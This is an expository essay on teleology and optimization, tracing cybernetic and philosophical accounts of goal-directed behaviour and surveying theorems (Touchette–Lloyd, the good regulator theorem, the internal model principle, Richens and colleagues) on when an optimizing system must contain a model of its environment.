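Thermostats and guided missiles were already standard examples in a debate about purpose that began during the Second World War. Philosophers call the study of ends and purposes teleology, a term that Christian Wolff coined in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Many participants in the debate wanted to explain goal-directed behaviour without assuming a mind or that future events cause present ones. Their main proposal was that a goal is a state to which a system reliably returns, which is close to what Flint later called optimization.

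### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study purpose in animals and machines by the same method, looking only at how a thing and its surroundings affect each other. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

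The essay narrows down behaviour in four steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else.
3. Purposeful behaviour uses negative feedback if the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does.
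4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where its target will be. A cat runs to where the mouse is going, but an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it.

A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it has no final condition to reach, even though its maker had a purpose. The essay is inconsistent about whether feedback is essential. It classes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the frog to correct, but it also suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback.

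Feedback does not guarantee convergence. If each correction overshoots by more than the last, the error grows, as it does near the root in the square-root program when the step size is too large. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that misses a moving light in this way. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient is trying to drink the water but spills it. Such a system has a goal and uses feedback, but it doesn't converge as Flint's definition requires.

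In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor replied that the 1943 essay's definition covers too much. One of his examples, as Tugby recounts in *Teleology* (2024), was a pendulum that swings in a gust of wind and then settles back to its lowest point. The phrase "definite relation" is broad enough to include even a boulder that rolls up against a wall. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the same year and seem to have accepted some very simple cases, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Flint later accepted the ball in the valley as well. Accepting the compass is harder to reconcile with the 1943 essay, which would seem to make it passive because a field outside the needle turns it.

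### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated adaptation as a search for stability. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he describes an organism as having essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits if it is to survive. When one of them leaves its limits, the organism keeps changing its behavior until the variable stays in range.

For example, suppose a machine multiplies an error by k at each step and picks a new k at random whenever the error exceeds 10 in magnitude. With k = 2, an error of 1 grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the machine picks again. If the new k is −1.5, the error grows to −24 and the machine picks once more. If the new k is instead 0.5, the error shrinks to 8, 4 and 2, and the machine keeps that value. The machine discards values of k that fail without ever calculating which ones would work.

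Ashby built a device of this kind, the homeostat, from four connected units, each with a swinging magnet and a switch with 25 positions. The switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swung too far, its switch moved to another position. When Ashby reversed a connection between two units, the switches would change position until the magnets settled again.

The homeostat fits Flint's definition if its state includes the switch positions as well as the magnets. The target set then contains the states in which the magnets are steady and the switches keep them steady. The homeostat is robust in that it can recover from a change to how its parts affect one another, whereas the square-root program fails if someone changes its step size too much.

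### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

ashby.info's *Directive correlation*, an index page for Ashby's journals, lists an entry from about 1961 on getting from "simple equilibrium to directive correlation". The second term comes from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which analyses a goal-directed response as one that matches its circumstances. Let C be an earlier condition, E a later state of the environment, R the system's response at the same time as E, and G the result. Then R is directively correlated with E for the result G if:

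1. different values of C, within some range, would have produced different values of both E and R;
2. each of those values of E would have come with a value of R that leads to G;
3. mismatched values of E and R would not have led to G.

A house that loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air needs 2 kilowatts of heating to stay at 20 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside, and 1 kilowatt when it is 10. If the weather at dawn (C) determines both the day's outside temperature (E) and a matching heater output (R), the house stays at 20 degrees (G) on either day. If the two were mismatched, with 2 kilowatts of heating on the 10-degree day, the house would warm to 30 degrees instead.

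Sommerhoff's definition of directive correlation depends on what would have happened in other weather, so watching the house on one freezing day cannot show whether there is a directive correlation. A heater stuck at 2 kilowatts would also keep the house at 20 degrees that day. Flint's definition similarly depends on what happens from every state in the basin, not only on the trajectory the system actually follows.

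### Nagel's compensating variables

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) gives a more general analysis of what he calls directively organized systems. In Tugby's reconstruction, it works as follows:

1. Choose a system S and a state G that S is in or could be in.
2. List the variables A, B, C and so on that determine whether S is in G.
3. Suppose S is in G and one variable changes by enough to take S out of G if the others stay the same. Nagel calls this a primary variation.
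4. S is directively organized towards G if its variables then change in a way that compensates, so that S stays in G, returns to it or at least heads back towards it.
5. The wider the range of primary variations for which S can compensate, the more directively organized it is.

For example, let a and b be numbers from 0 to 7, and let G be any state where a + b = 7. At each step, the rule leaves a unchanged and sets b to 7 − a. If the state is (3, 4) and someone changes a to 5, the sum rises to 9, but at the next step b falls to 2 and the sum returns to 7. If b could not go below 2, the rule could compensate only for values of a from 0 to 5.

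Nagel's main biological example is the water content of blood, which stays near 90% in mammals. If it rises, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less.

Nagel's fourth step resembles Flint's condition that a system must recover from disturbance, and the range in his fifth step resembles a basin. But a ball in a bowl also recovers from disturbance, and Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed. He therefore added that the variables must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

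The Watt governor, which has two weights on arms that spin with a steam engine, illustrates what he had in mind. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because no law of nature connects the two. In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of motion determine the force pushing the ball back for any given displacement. A thermostat qualifies for the same reason as the governor. Its metal strip has to bend as the room warms, but no law of nature connects the strip to a boiler until someone wires them together.

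### Whether independence excludes the pendulum

The result depends on which variables one chooses. A pendulum's displacement determines the force pulling it back, so those two variables are not independent, but its angle and velocity are, since any angle is possible with any velocity. Suppose someone pushes a pendulum that is hanging still. The push changes its velocity and the bob rises. Its displacement then slows it and turns it back, while friction removes the remaining energy. The change in angle has helped to compensate for the change in velocity, so the pendulum meets the criterion when described by these two independent variables.

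Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), tests six versions of the requirement and finds that none of them works.

| Version of the requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length independently of gravity |
| It has at least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
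| Its independent restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because their restoring forces adjust to match the disturbance |
| The same, except for any balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl passes, because the balance disappears if someone breaks the bowl |
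| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if it has enough extra machinery |

For the last case, Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version is Nagel's own, from his 1977 lectures *Teleology Revisited*, where he responded to earlier criticism. Bedau's answer to it seems right. A bowl is as much part of the system's structure as the link between governor and engine, and physics does not require either to be there.

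Another way to exclude the pendulum is to require negative feedback, with a sensor that detects the error and a mechanism that responds to it. Tugby says that pendulums and balls in bowls clearly lack this. But a ball's position affects its velocity, which affects its position, so there is a causal loop. To exclude the ball, one has to say what distinguishes a sensor from a part that other parts merely affect.

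Nagel was unsure where to draw the line between goal-directed processes and others. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from 1961 in which Nagel points out that people once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each was heading for its natural place. Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. But he was unwilling to give up the distinction, because nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed and the term would be superfluous.

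This objection also applies to Flint's definition, though with less force. Flint excludes some equilibria by requiring a basin larger than the target set, and he ranks the rest by robustness. Nagel also thought directive organization comes in degrees. Tugby therefore wonders why we should not call the ball goal-directed to a very small degree and a homing missile goal-directed to a much larger one.

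### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau concludes that the pendulum is not goal-directed because it lacks value, not because it is too simple. He imagines a creature with an organ made of a marble in a bowl, which gives it a sense of balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble moves exactly as it would in any other bowl, but its return to the bottom now benefits the creature, so it is part of a goal-directed system. For Bedau, needing something in order to continue is not enough to benefit from it. A whirlpool in a draining bath and a plant both need water, but only the plant can be better or worse off.

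If Bedau is right, no condition on a system's states and update rule is enough to make it goal-directed. Two marbles could have the same target set, basin and robustness while only one serves a goal. This would not refute Flint's definition of optimization, but an account of agents would need something besides a stricter kind of convergence.

A weapon that pursues unintended targets is a difficult case for Bedau. Rosenblueth and Wiener suggested in 1950 that a complex weapon might turn out to pursue targets its designer never intended, adjusting its course when they moved and finding another route when something blocked its way. Bedau allows for goals that are not actually valuable, as long as a suitable person believed or intended that they would be. But nobody intended these targets, and the weapon still seems to be pursuing them.

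### Goals that a system never reaches

Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raises the problem that an animal can have a goal without converging on it, the reverse of the pendulum, which converges without having a goal. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, but no amount of waiting will produce one. These theories require that the cat be able to reach its goal by several routes, and it has none. Accounts based on feedback have a further problem, since the cat cannot be receiving signals from a mouse that doesn't exist.

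One reply is to define the goal by what would happen in other circumstances. In a later example of Scheffler's, which Tugby considers, a dog paws at the door of a cave. Nobody opens the door, but the dog would leave if someone did, and this is supposed to make leaving its goal.

This reply faces two main objections. The first, which Tugby develops from the work of the philosopher Lowell Nissen, is that the dog might change its mind. If it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold air and stay in the cave, although it had been trying to get out. Requiring that the dog's goal stay the same would make the definition of a goal circular. Specifying "ideal" conditions does not help much either, because one has to know what the dog wants to say which conditions are ideal. The second objection is that something has to make it true that the dog would leave, and the obvious candidate is that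 it wants to.

The second objection, which concerns ordinary failure, is not a serious problem for definitions based on convergence, because a dynamical system's update rule determines what would happen from every state. Under the halving rule, a system that someone resets to 7 after every second step never reaches 0, but it would if left alone. The rule alone makes this true, without reference to a goal.

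The first objection is harder to answer. In freezing weather, the state in which the door opens is outside the basin for "dog outside the cave", so convergence does not correctly identify what the dog was trying to do. Similarly, if a system consists of the cat and a room without mice, no trajectory leads to a caught mouse. Including rooms with mice among the possible states does not help, because the actual room is still outside the basin. Flint could accept this and say that a room with an empty mousehole is not optimizing for caught mice. He would then have to accept that an agent can pursue a goal without being part of a system that optimizes for it. The ball is already an example of an optimizing system with no agent.

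### Several end states at once

Suppose a mouse does appear and the cat catches it. The cat now has a meal, the house has one fewer mouse and there is blood on the floor. As with a tree's height and the shade beneath it, we cannot tell from convergence alone which of these results was the goal. The goal is even harder to identify when the behaviour fails. In Tugby's example, a baby cries at night while his parents sleep through it. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, but since nobody came, there is no outcome to help us tell which.

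A definition based on convergence can rule out some candidates. The halving rule ends in {0}, but also in {0, 1} and in the set of even numbers, and one can choose the smallest of these. Choosing the smallest set does not help with the cat, because that set contains the states in which all the results occur together.

One can also look for disturbances that separate the results. A thermostat normally keeps both its sensor and the room at 20 degrees. If someone puts a warm lamp beside the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold while the sensor stays close to 20. This suggests that the thermostat's target is the sensor's temperature, although its owner wanted a warm room. Scheffler's problem therefore affects Flint's definition. Tests of this kind can rule out some possible targets, but several may remain, and the remaining ones may not include the target anyone intended.

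Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, the position of the dial could be the representation. This would allow a system to have a goal that it never reaches, and would determine which of many possible goals it has. It would also fit an older definition, cited in Ralph Barton Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), on which an action is purposeful if it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. But Adams's proposal needs an account of what makes the dial represent the temperature of the room and not that of the sensor. If it does so only because people read it that way, the goal belongs to those people. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, one attributes to a system the beliefs and desires that best predict its behavior, without looking for a representation.

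### History or surroundings

In the 1970s, Larry Wright argued that a behaviour's goal depends on why the behaviour occurs. For Wright, a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. Cats wait at mouseholes because waiting there has often led to a meal, either for them or for their ancestors. Side effects such as blood on the floor are not goals, because they don't explain why cats wait. The analysis also covers a cat waiting at an empty hole, because the explanation refers to what waiting generally achieves. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that some behaviour learned through reward is goal-directed by Wright's standard.

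Wright's analysis excludes the ball, which rolls down because of gravity and the slope, not because rolling down has led to the bottom before. But it seems to include the homeostat, which keeps a switch position because that position keeps the magnets steady. It can also include accidents. Christopher Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976) criticizes Wright's parallel account of what parts are for. It describes a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose and passes out before he can repair the hose. The leak continues because it has knocked him out, but knocking him out is not its purpose. According to Suppes, Nagel had a different objection, that Wright modelled biological functions too closely on conscious choice, whereas no agent does the selecting in natural selection.

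Flint's definition takes no account of a system's history, so it cannot include Wright's condition. For Wright, the growth of a tree that formed by chance would not, at least at first, be for the sake of anything. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, keep convergence but look to the present for a standard that separates goals from side effects. They describe goals as temporary attractors in an organism's sensing and movement, and connect them to how the organism maintains itself. A result that contributes to self-maintenance could then count as a goal, while a mere side effect would not.

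In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea instead looks outside the goal-directed system, arguing that it moves within a larger structure that guides it without determining every move. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, for example, is inside a region where the sugar concentration rises in one direction. If something knocks the bacterium off course, it is still inside that region and can find its way again. The surrounding structure therefore explains why the bacterium can recover from errors and start from many places. A torpedo homing in on a ship's noise works the same way. McShea also applies the idea to people, treating a want as a larger structure within which particular thoughts and actions take place.

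This approach gives a simple account of the cat, because the smell of mice around the hole can guide it even if the mice have gone. It also suggests treating the ball as a marginal case, because the surrounding valley guides it but leaves it very little freedom. McShea accepts such matters of degree, and in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) warn against forcing every question into a choice between two answers.

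McShea and Flint both take the surroundings into account, but only McShea divides the system into a thing that moves and a structure that guides it. The surroundings cannot fully explain a bacterium's direction, because a dead bacterium in the same sugar gradient only drifts. The direction also depends on how a living bacterium senses the sugar and changes its swimming in response.

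## When optimization requires information about the environment

A bacterium has to sense sugar to swim towards it, but a ball reaches the bottom of a valley without sensing anything. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a system has any information about its surroundings. Researchers in agent foundations want to know when a system that reliably brings about an outcome must contain a model of its environment.

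The question of when optimization requires information about the environment is part of the agent structure problem, which asks whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. In 2024, Altair asked whether a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well across a wide range of environments must have the parts people expect an agent to have. These include a model of the world, a representation of what it values and a way of making plans. A table that lists a good action for every situation is a counterexample. But a table covering many varied situations would be enormous, so the answer may depend on how much memory the policy has.

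Several theorems address the part of the problem that concerns models. They make different assumptions, and they mean different things by a model.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state of the environment before an action, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The dynamics give the probability of each Y for every combination of X and A. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) compares two kinds of policy. A blind policy chooses A without information about X, either by always taking the same action or by choosing at random. A sighted policy's choice depends on X. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.

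The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

- H(X) − H(Y) is the entropy reduction that the policy achieves from a given starting distribution.
- B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve under the same dynamics, from any starting distribution.
- I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, or how many bits someone would learn about the state by seeing the action.

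Every bit of entropy reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the environment. Touchette and Lloyd had already derived the result from the physics of closed systems in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), using the same reasoning that explains why Maxwell's demon needs a memory. Their later proof uses only probability:

1. Consider only the cases in which the policy takes a particular action a. In these cases it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes a would do, starting from the distribution of X given a. So H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.
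2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about Y, on average, as someone who does. So H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B.
4. Adding I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides gives the theorem.

Some policies reach the limit exactly. Suppose the state is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the policy can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is zero. If a policy flips the bit whenever its sensor reads 1, and the sensor is always right, it removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the policy has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. If the sensor is always wrong, the policy again removes a full bit, but the state always ends at 1 instead of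 0.

### A guessing game with five bits

Alfred Harwood's 2025 exposition of the theorem uses a game in which a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random. A player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who can't see the computer's digits can lower the entropy only slightly. Entering 11111 every time changes only the string 11111, which becomes 00000, and this lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees some of the digits can copy those and enter 1 for the rest.

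| Digits seen | Final entropy | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem guarantees | Actual mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The guarantee in the fourth column is weak because B is a whole bit, although the blind player removes only 0.06 bits here. B is the maximum over all starting distributions. If the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who always enters 11111 gets 00000 every time and removes one bit. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the exposition, shows that no blind player can do better from any starting distribution.

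An observer can guarantee a higher minimum for the player's information by choosing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, a player who sees the first four digits always matches. This removes 4 bits, so the player must have at least 3 bits of information. An observer who knows the player's actions can instead use the inequality in step 2 directly, which raises the guaranteed minimum for the four-digit player in the original game from 1.17 bits to 3.06.

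The theorem would be false if B were defined using only the actual starting distribution. Suppose that after a wrong guess the computer outputs a random string other than 00000, and that it again picks only strings that end in 1. A blind player can then finish with no less than 4.95 bits of entropy, a rise of 0.95, so B would be −0.95. A player who sees four digits removes 4 bits of entropy using 4 bits of information, but the theorem would limit this player to 3.05 bits. With B defined as the maximum over all starts, B is zero in this version of the game, and the limit is 4 bits.

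### What blind policies can achieve

Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the sound outside. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it, so their internal state has a lot of mutual information with the source. The theorem treats the two differently because a reduction is evidence of information only if it exceeds B, the most that any blind device could achieve. The theorem still allows a lot of optimization without information. For example, if the environment sends every state to the same place regardless of the action, B accounts for the whole reduction.

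The result depends on how one divides the action from the environment. If we treat the halving rule as part of the environment, a blind policy reduces entropy by one bit per step, and no information is necessary. We can also describe each step as subtracting a number from x, and treat that number as the action. Subtracting a fixed number (and wrapping round from 0 to 7) only shuffles the states, so B is now zero. Halving 6 requires subtracting 3, while halving 2 requires subtracting 1, so the action must contain information about x, 2.25 bits of it from a uniform start. The rule is the same under both descriptions, so the theorem cannot show that the information belongs to a separate agent.

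B also counts blind policies that make the wrong outcome certain. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the task is to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. Someone who succeeds on 99% of days must have at least 0.92 bits of information about each day's weather. But the blind policy of staying at home every day guarantees failure, which removes the full bit of uncertainty about success. B is therefore 1 bit, and the theorem does not prove that the successful person knows anything about the weather.

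Replacing entropy with expected utility does not help, because a blind policy can do at least as well as any sighted one if we choose the starting state that suits it best. This makes B as large as any policy's gain. A 2026 extension instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal distribution. It compares a policy with the best blind policy for that goal. In the umbrella example, this gives a positive lower bound on information, though a correction term weakens the bound.

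Having information doesn't guarantee using it well. A player in the five-bit game who sees every digit and enters the opposite string has 5 bits of mutual information but never matches. Touchette and Lloyd give a less obvious example, where a controller tries to bring a variable to zero by subtracting a noisy reading of it. If the variable and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, the reading contains half a bit of information about the variable. Subtracting the whole reading leaves only noise with the same entropy as the original variable, so it removes no entropy. Subtracting half of the reading removes half a bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

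The exchange of one bit for one bit also depends on measuring optimization by entropy. Suppose instead that someone receives a random goal, and we measure how many bits of that goal appear in the outcome. Suppose also that a machine prints a million-bit message only if the accompanying 50-bit password is correct. A user who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while a user who knows it can print any message, so 50 bits of information give the user a million bits of control.

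### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a stronger claim in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They define the best regulator as the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome Z, which depends on the system's state S and the regulator's response R.

In the best regulator, each state leads to only one outcome. If the regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall. If several responses to a state produce the same outcome, choosing among them at random adds unnecessary complexity. Without this complexity, R is determined by S, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

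This is a weak sense of "model". The heater described earlier, whose output depends on the outside temperature, is a model of the weather by this definition. But if the weather made no difference to the house, a heater with a single fixed setting would count too, because a constant response is also determined by the state. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes S perfectly, so it doesn't have to infer S.

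The theorem also covers fewer regulators than the title suggests, because it applies only to those without unnecessary complexity. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, as John Baez and John Wentworth had in earlier blog posts. "Good" here means only that the outcome is predictable. If street cleaners could keep a city clean only on some days, doing nothing might produce a lower entropy, because the streets would always be full of rubbish.

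### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's 2021 version adds a memory and a second round of information. The regulator first receives data X about the system and stores something, M, in its memory. Then it learns which task it faces, and it must choose a response using only M and the task. The result requires four conditions:

1. The regulator's responses are the best possible for its tasks.
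2. It has to use M because it can no longer consult X.
3. M contains no more information than the regulator needs.
4. The tasks are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over S call for different responses in at least one task.

Under these conditions, M corresponds exactly to the posterior distribution of S, the probabilities of the system's states given the data. Two sets of data that lead to the same probabilities call for the same response in every task, so M doesn't need to distinguish them. M must distinguish sets that lead to different probabilities, because some task requires different responses to them.

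For example, suppose a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A regulator sees three tosses and will later be offered a bet that the coin favours heads.

| Heads in three tosses | Odds that the coin favours heads | Win 1, lose 10 | Win 1, lose 1 | Win 10, lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 27 | decline | decline | decline |
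| 1 | 1 to 3 | decline | decline | accept |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | decline | accept | accept |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | accept | accept | accept |

If the only possible bet is the even one, the regulator just needs to store whether there were more heads than tails. If it might be given any of the three bets, it has to store the number of heads, which determines the probabilities. It can discard the order of the tosses, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

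The memory might contain only a digit from 0 to 3. A reader could not tell from the digit alone that it stands for a probability or concerns a coin. Its connection to the odds depends on how the rest of the regulator uses it, so it may be more accurate to say that the whole regulator contains the model.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a room would lose 1 degree at each step without heating, and a heater adds half a degree for each degree the room is below its target. The room settles 2 degrees too cold, where the heating balances the loss.

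To remove this error, the controller can also keep a running total of past errors and add a tenth of a degree of heating for each unit of the total. The room then returns to its target, and the total settles at 10, which provides the 1 degree of heating needed at each step. If the loss rises to 2 degrees, the total settles at 20. When the room is at its target, both the heat loss and the total stay constant, so the total is a simple model of the loss. If the loss rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a part that could oscillate at the same frequency.

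Francis and Wonham proved a general version for linear systems. A controller that completely cancels some class of disturbances, and still does so after small changes to the system it controls, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Without the requirement to withstand changes, an engineer who knew that the loss would always be 1 degree could build a heater that supplies 1 degree more at every step, without a running total. The principle requires a model only of the disturbances, not of everything else in the room.

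### Beliefs without further assumptions

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that applies to every good regulator, including simple robots and animals that seem to have no model. They describe the agent and environment as two deterministic machines. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state then determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, which updates the agent's state.

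An observer chooses a "good set" G of joint states, each a pair of an agent state and an environment state. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the joint system never leaves once inside. By definition, an agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

A simple thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by 1 degree per step while the heater is on and cools by 1 degree while it is off. The thermostat turns off when the room reaches 21 degrees and on when it falls to 19, but at 20 it makes no change. If G is every state in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, R can contain four pairs:

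- heater on, with the room at 19 or 20;
- heater off, with the room at 20 or 21.

When the heater is on, the thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After another step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. A reading of 21 turns the heater off, and the new belief, 20 or 21, is consistent with the reading. A reading of 20 leaves the heater on and the belief at 19 or 20. A careful reasoner would now be certain that the room is at 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget information, as long as it never rules out the true state.

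They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way, with each belief consistent with the last and guaranteeing that the goal is met. The proof mostly restates the definition of R. Trajectories that start in R stay in R, so the beliefs never rule out the true state. R also lies within G, so every belief implies that the goal is met. The proof does not require the regulator to be optimal or simple, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

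The good set can also concern only the agent's own state. An animal that keeps its body temperature within limits therefore has a model of its surroundings in this sense, even if it has no other goal.

However, the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single belief that never changes. A rigid bottle cap likewise always "believes" that the water is inside. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each new clue. The theorem covers all three cases, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between them. They also stress that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the set R, and that other choices would give the same system different beliefs.

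### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that any state can be reached from any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, which chooses each action based on the history so far and a goal that someone supplies.

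A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the policy alone with an error of at most

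√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent goals with two incompatible options and see which one it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We can tell the agent to press it 100 times and make it choose, with its first action, whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 30%, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30, so we can infer the probability from the value of k at which it switches. The agent may have to return to the lever after each attempt, which is one reason for assuming that every state can be reached from every other.

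| True probability P | Longest sequence n | Failure rate δ | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.004 |

An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences. It need not know much about rare events, since the error of 0.004 in the last row is four times the probability itself. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about failure rates. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

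The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a version of the main result for cases with randomness and incomplete observation.

### From correlation to model, and from model to agent

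Having information about the environment's present state is weaker than having a model of how the environment works. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem supports only the conclusion that a policy has such information, in the sense that its actions are correlated with the state. *Proof Explained* lists as an open question whether a similar theorem could show that a policy also models the dynamics. The other theorems support stronger conclusions, but each also applies to something that few people would call an agent.

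| Result | What the system must have | A simple system that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Touchette–Lloyd | actions correlated with the state | a device that flips every 1 to 0 |
| Conant and Ashby | responses determined by the state | a heater with one setting |
| Wentworth's version | a memory that distinguishes different probabilities | a counter of heads with a list of bets to accept |
| Internal model principle | a copy of the process behind the disturbances | a heater with a running total |
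| Virgo and colleagues | states that an observer can interpret as beliefs | a doorstop |
| Richens and colleagues | choices that reveal the environment's probabilities | a vast table of actions for every goal and situation |

Wentworth's version best supports the claim that the system stores a model, because it concerns the contents of a memory. But it requires that memory to be as small as possible, and a regulator with more memory than it needs could keep all of its data. Richens and colleagues best support the claim that an agent contains a model of the dynamics, but by "contain" they mean that someone can calculate the model from the agent's choices. The agent may never perform that calculation or use the model to plan.

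None of these theorems shows that having a model makes a system an agent. A weather-forecasting program can have an excellent model of the atmosphere without trying to change it. The theorems assume a system that already regulates something or pursues goals, so they can't explain what makes it do so. In Virgo and colleagues' framework, the observer supplies the goal, and in Richens and colleagues', the goal is an input to the policy.

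Richens and colleagues compare their result with two established methods. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to infer the goal. Their method uses a policy and its goals to infer the model. Each method needs two of the three, but someone watching an unfamiliar system has at most its policy and would have to infer both the model and the goal.

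## What makes an optimizing system an agent

Anyone who tries to infer a system's goal assumes that it has one. Meeting Flint's definition doesn't show that this assumption is true, because a ball in a valley also meets the definition. *The ground of optimization* places goal-directed agents within the class of optimizing systems, and optimizing systems within the class of AI services.

The classes aren't quite nested in this way. Trees and balls optimize by Flint's definition without being AI services. An agent also need not be part of a system that optimizes for its goal, as the cat at the empty mousehole shows. More importantly, Flint doesn't say what qualifies a system for the innermost class.

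### Learning in unfamiliar environments

Flint accepts that agents differ from other optimizing systems but doesn't explain how, and Kosoy objects to this gap. Kosoy argues that agency is optimization plus learning. An optimizing system steers one particular world towards an outcome, while an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

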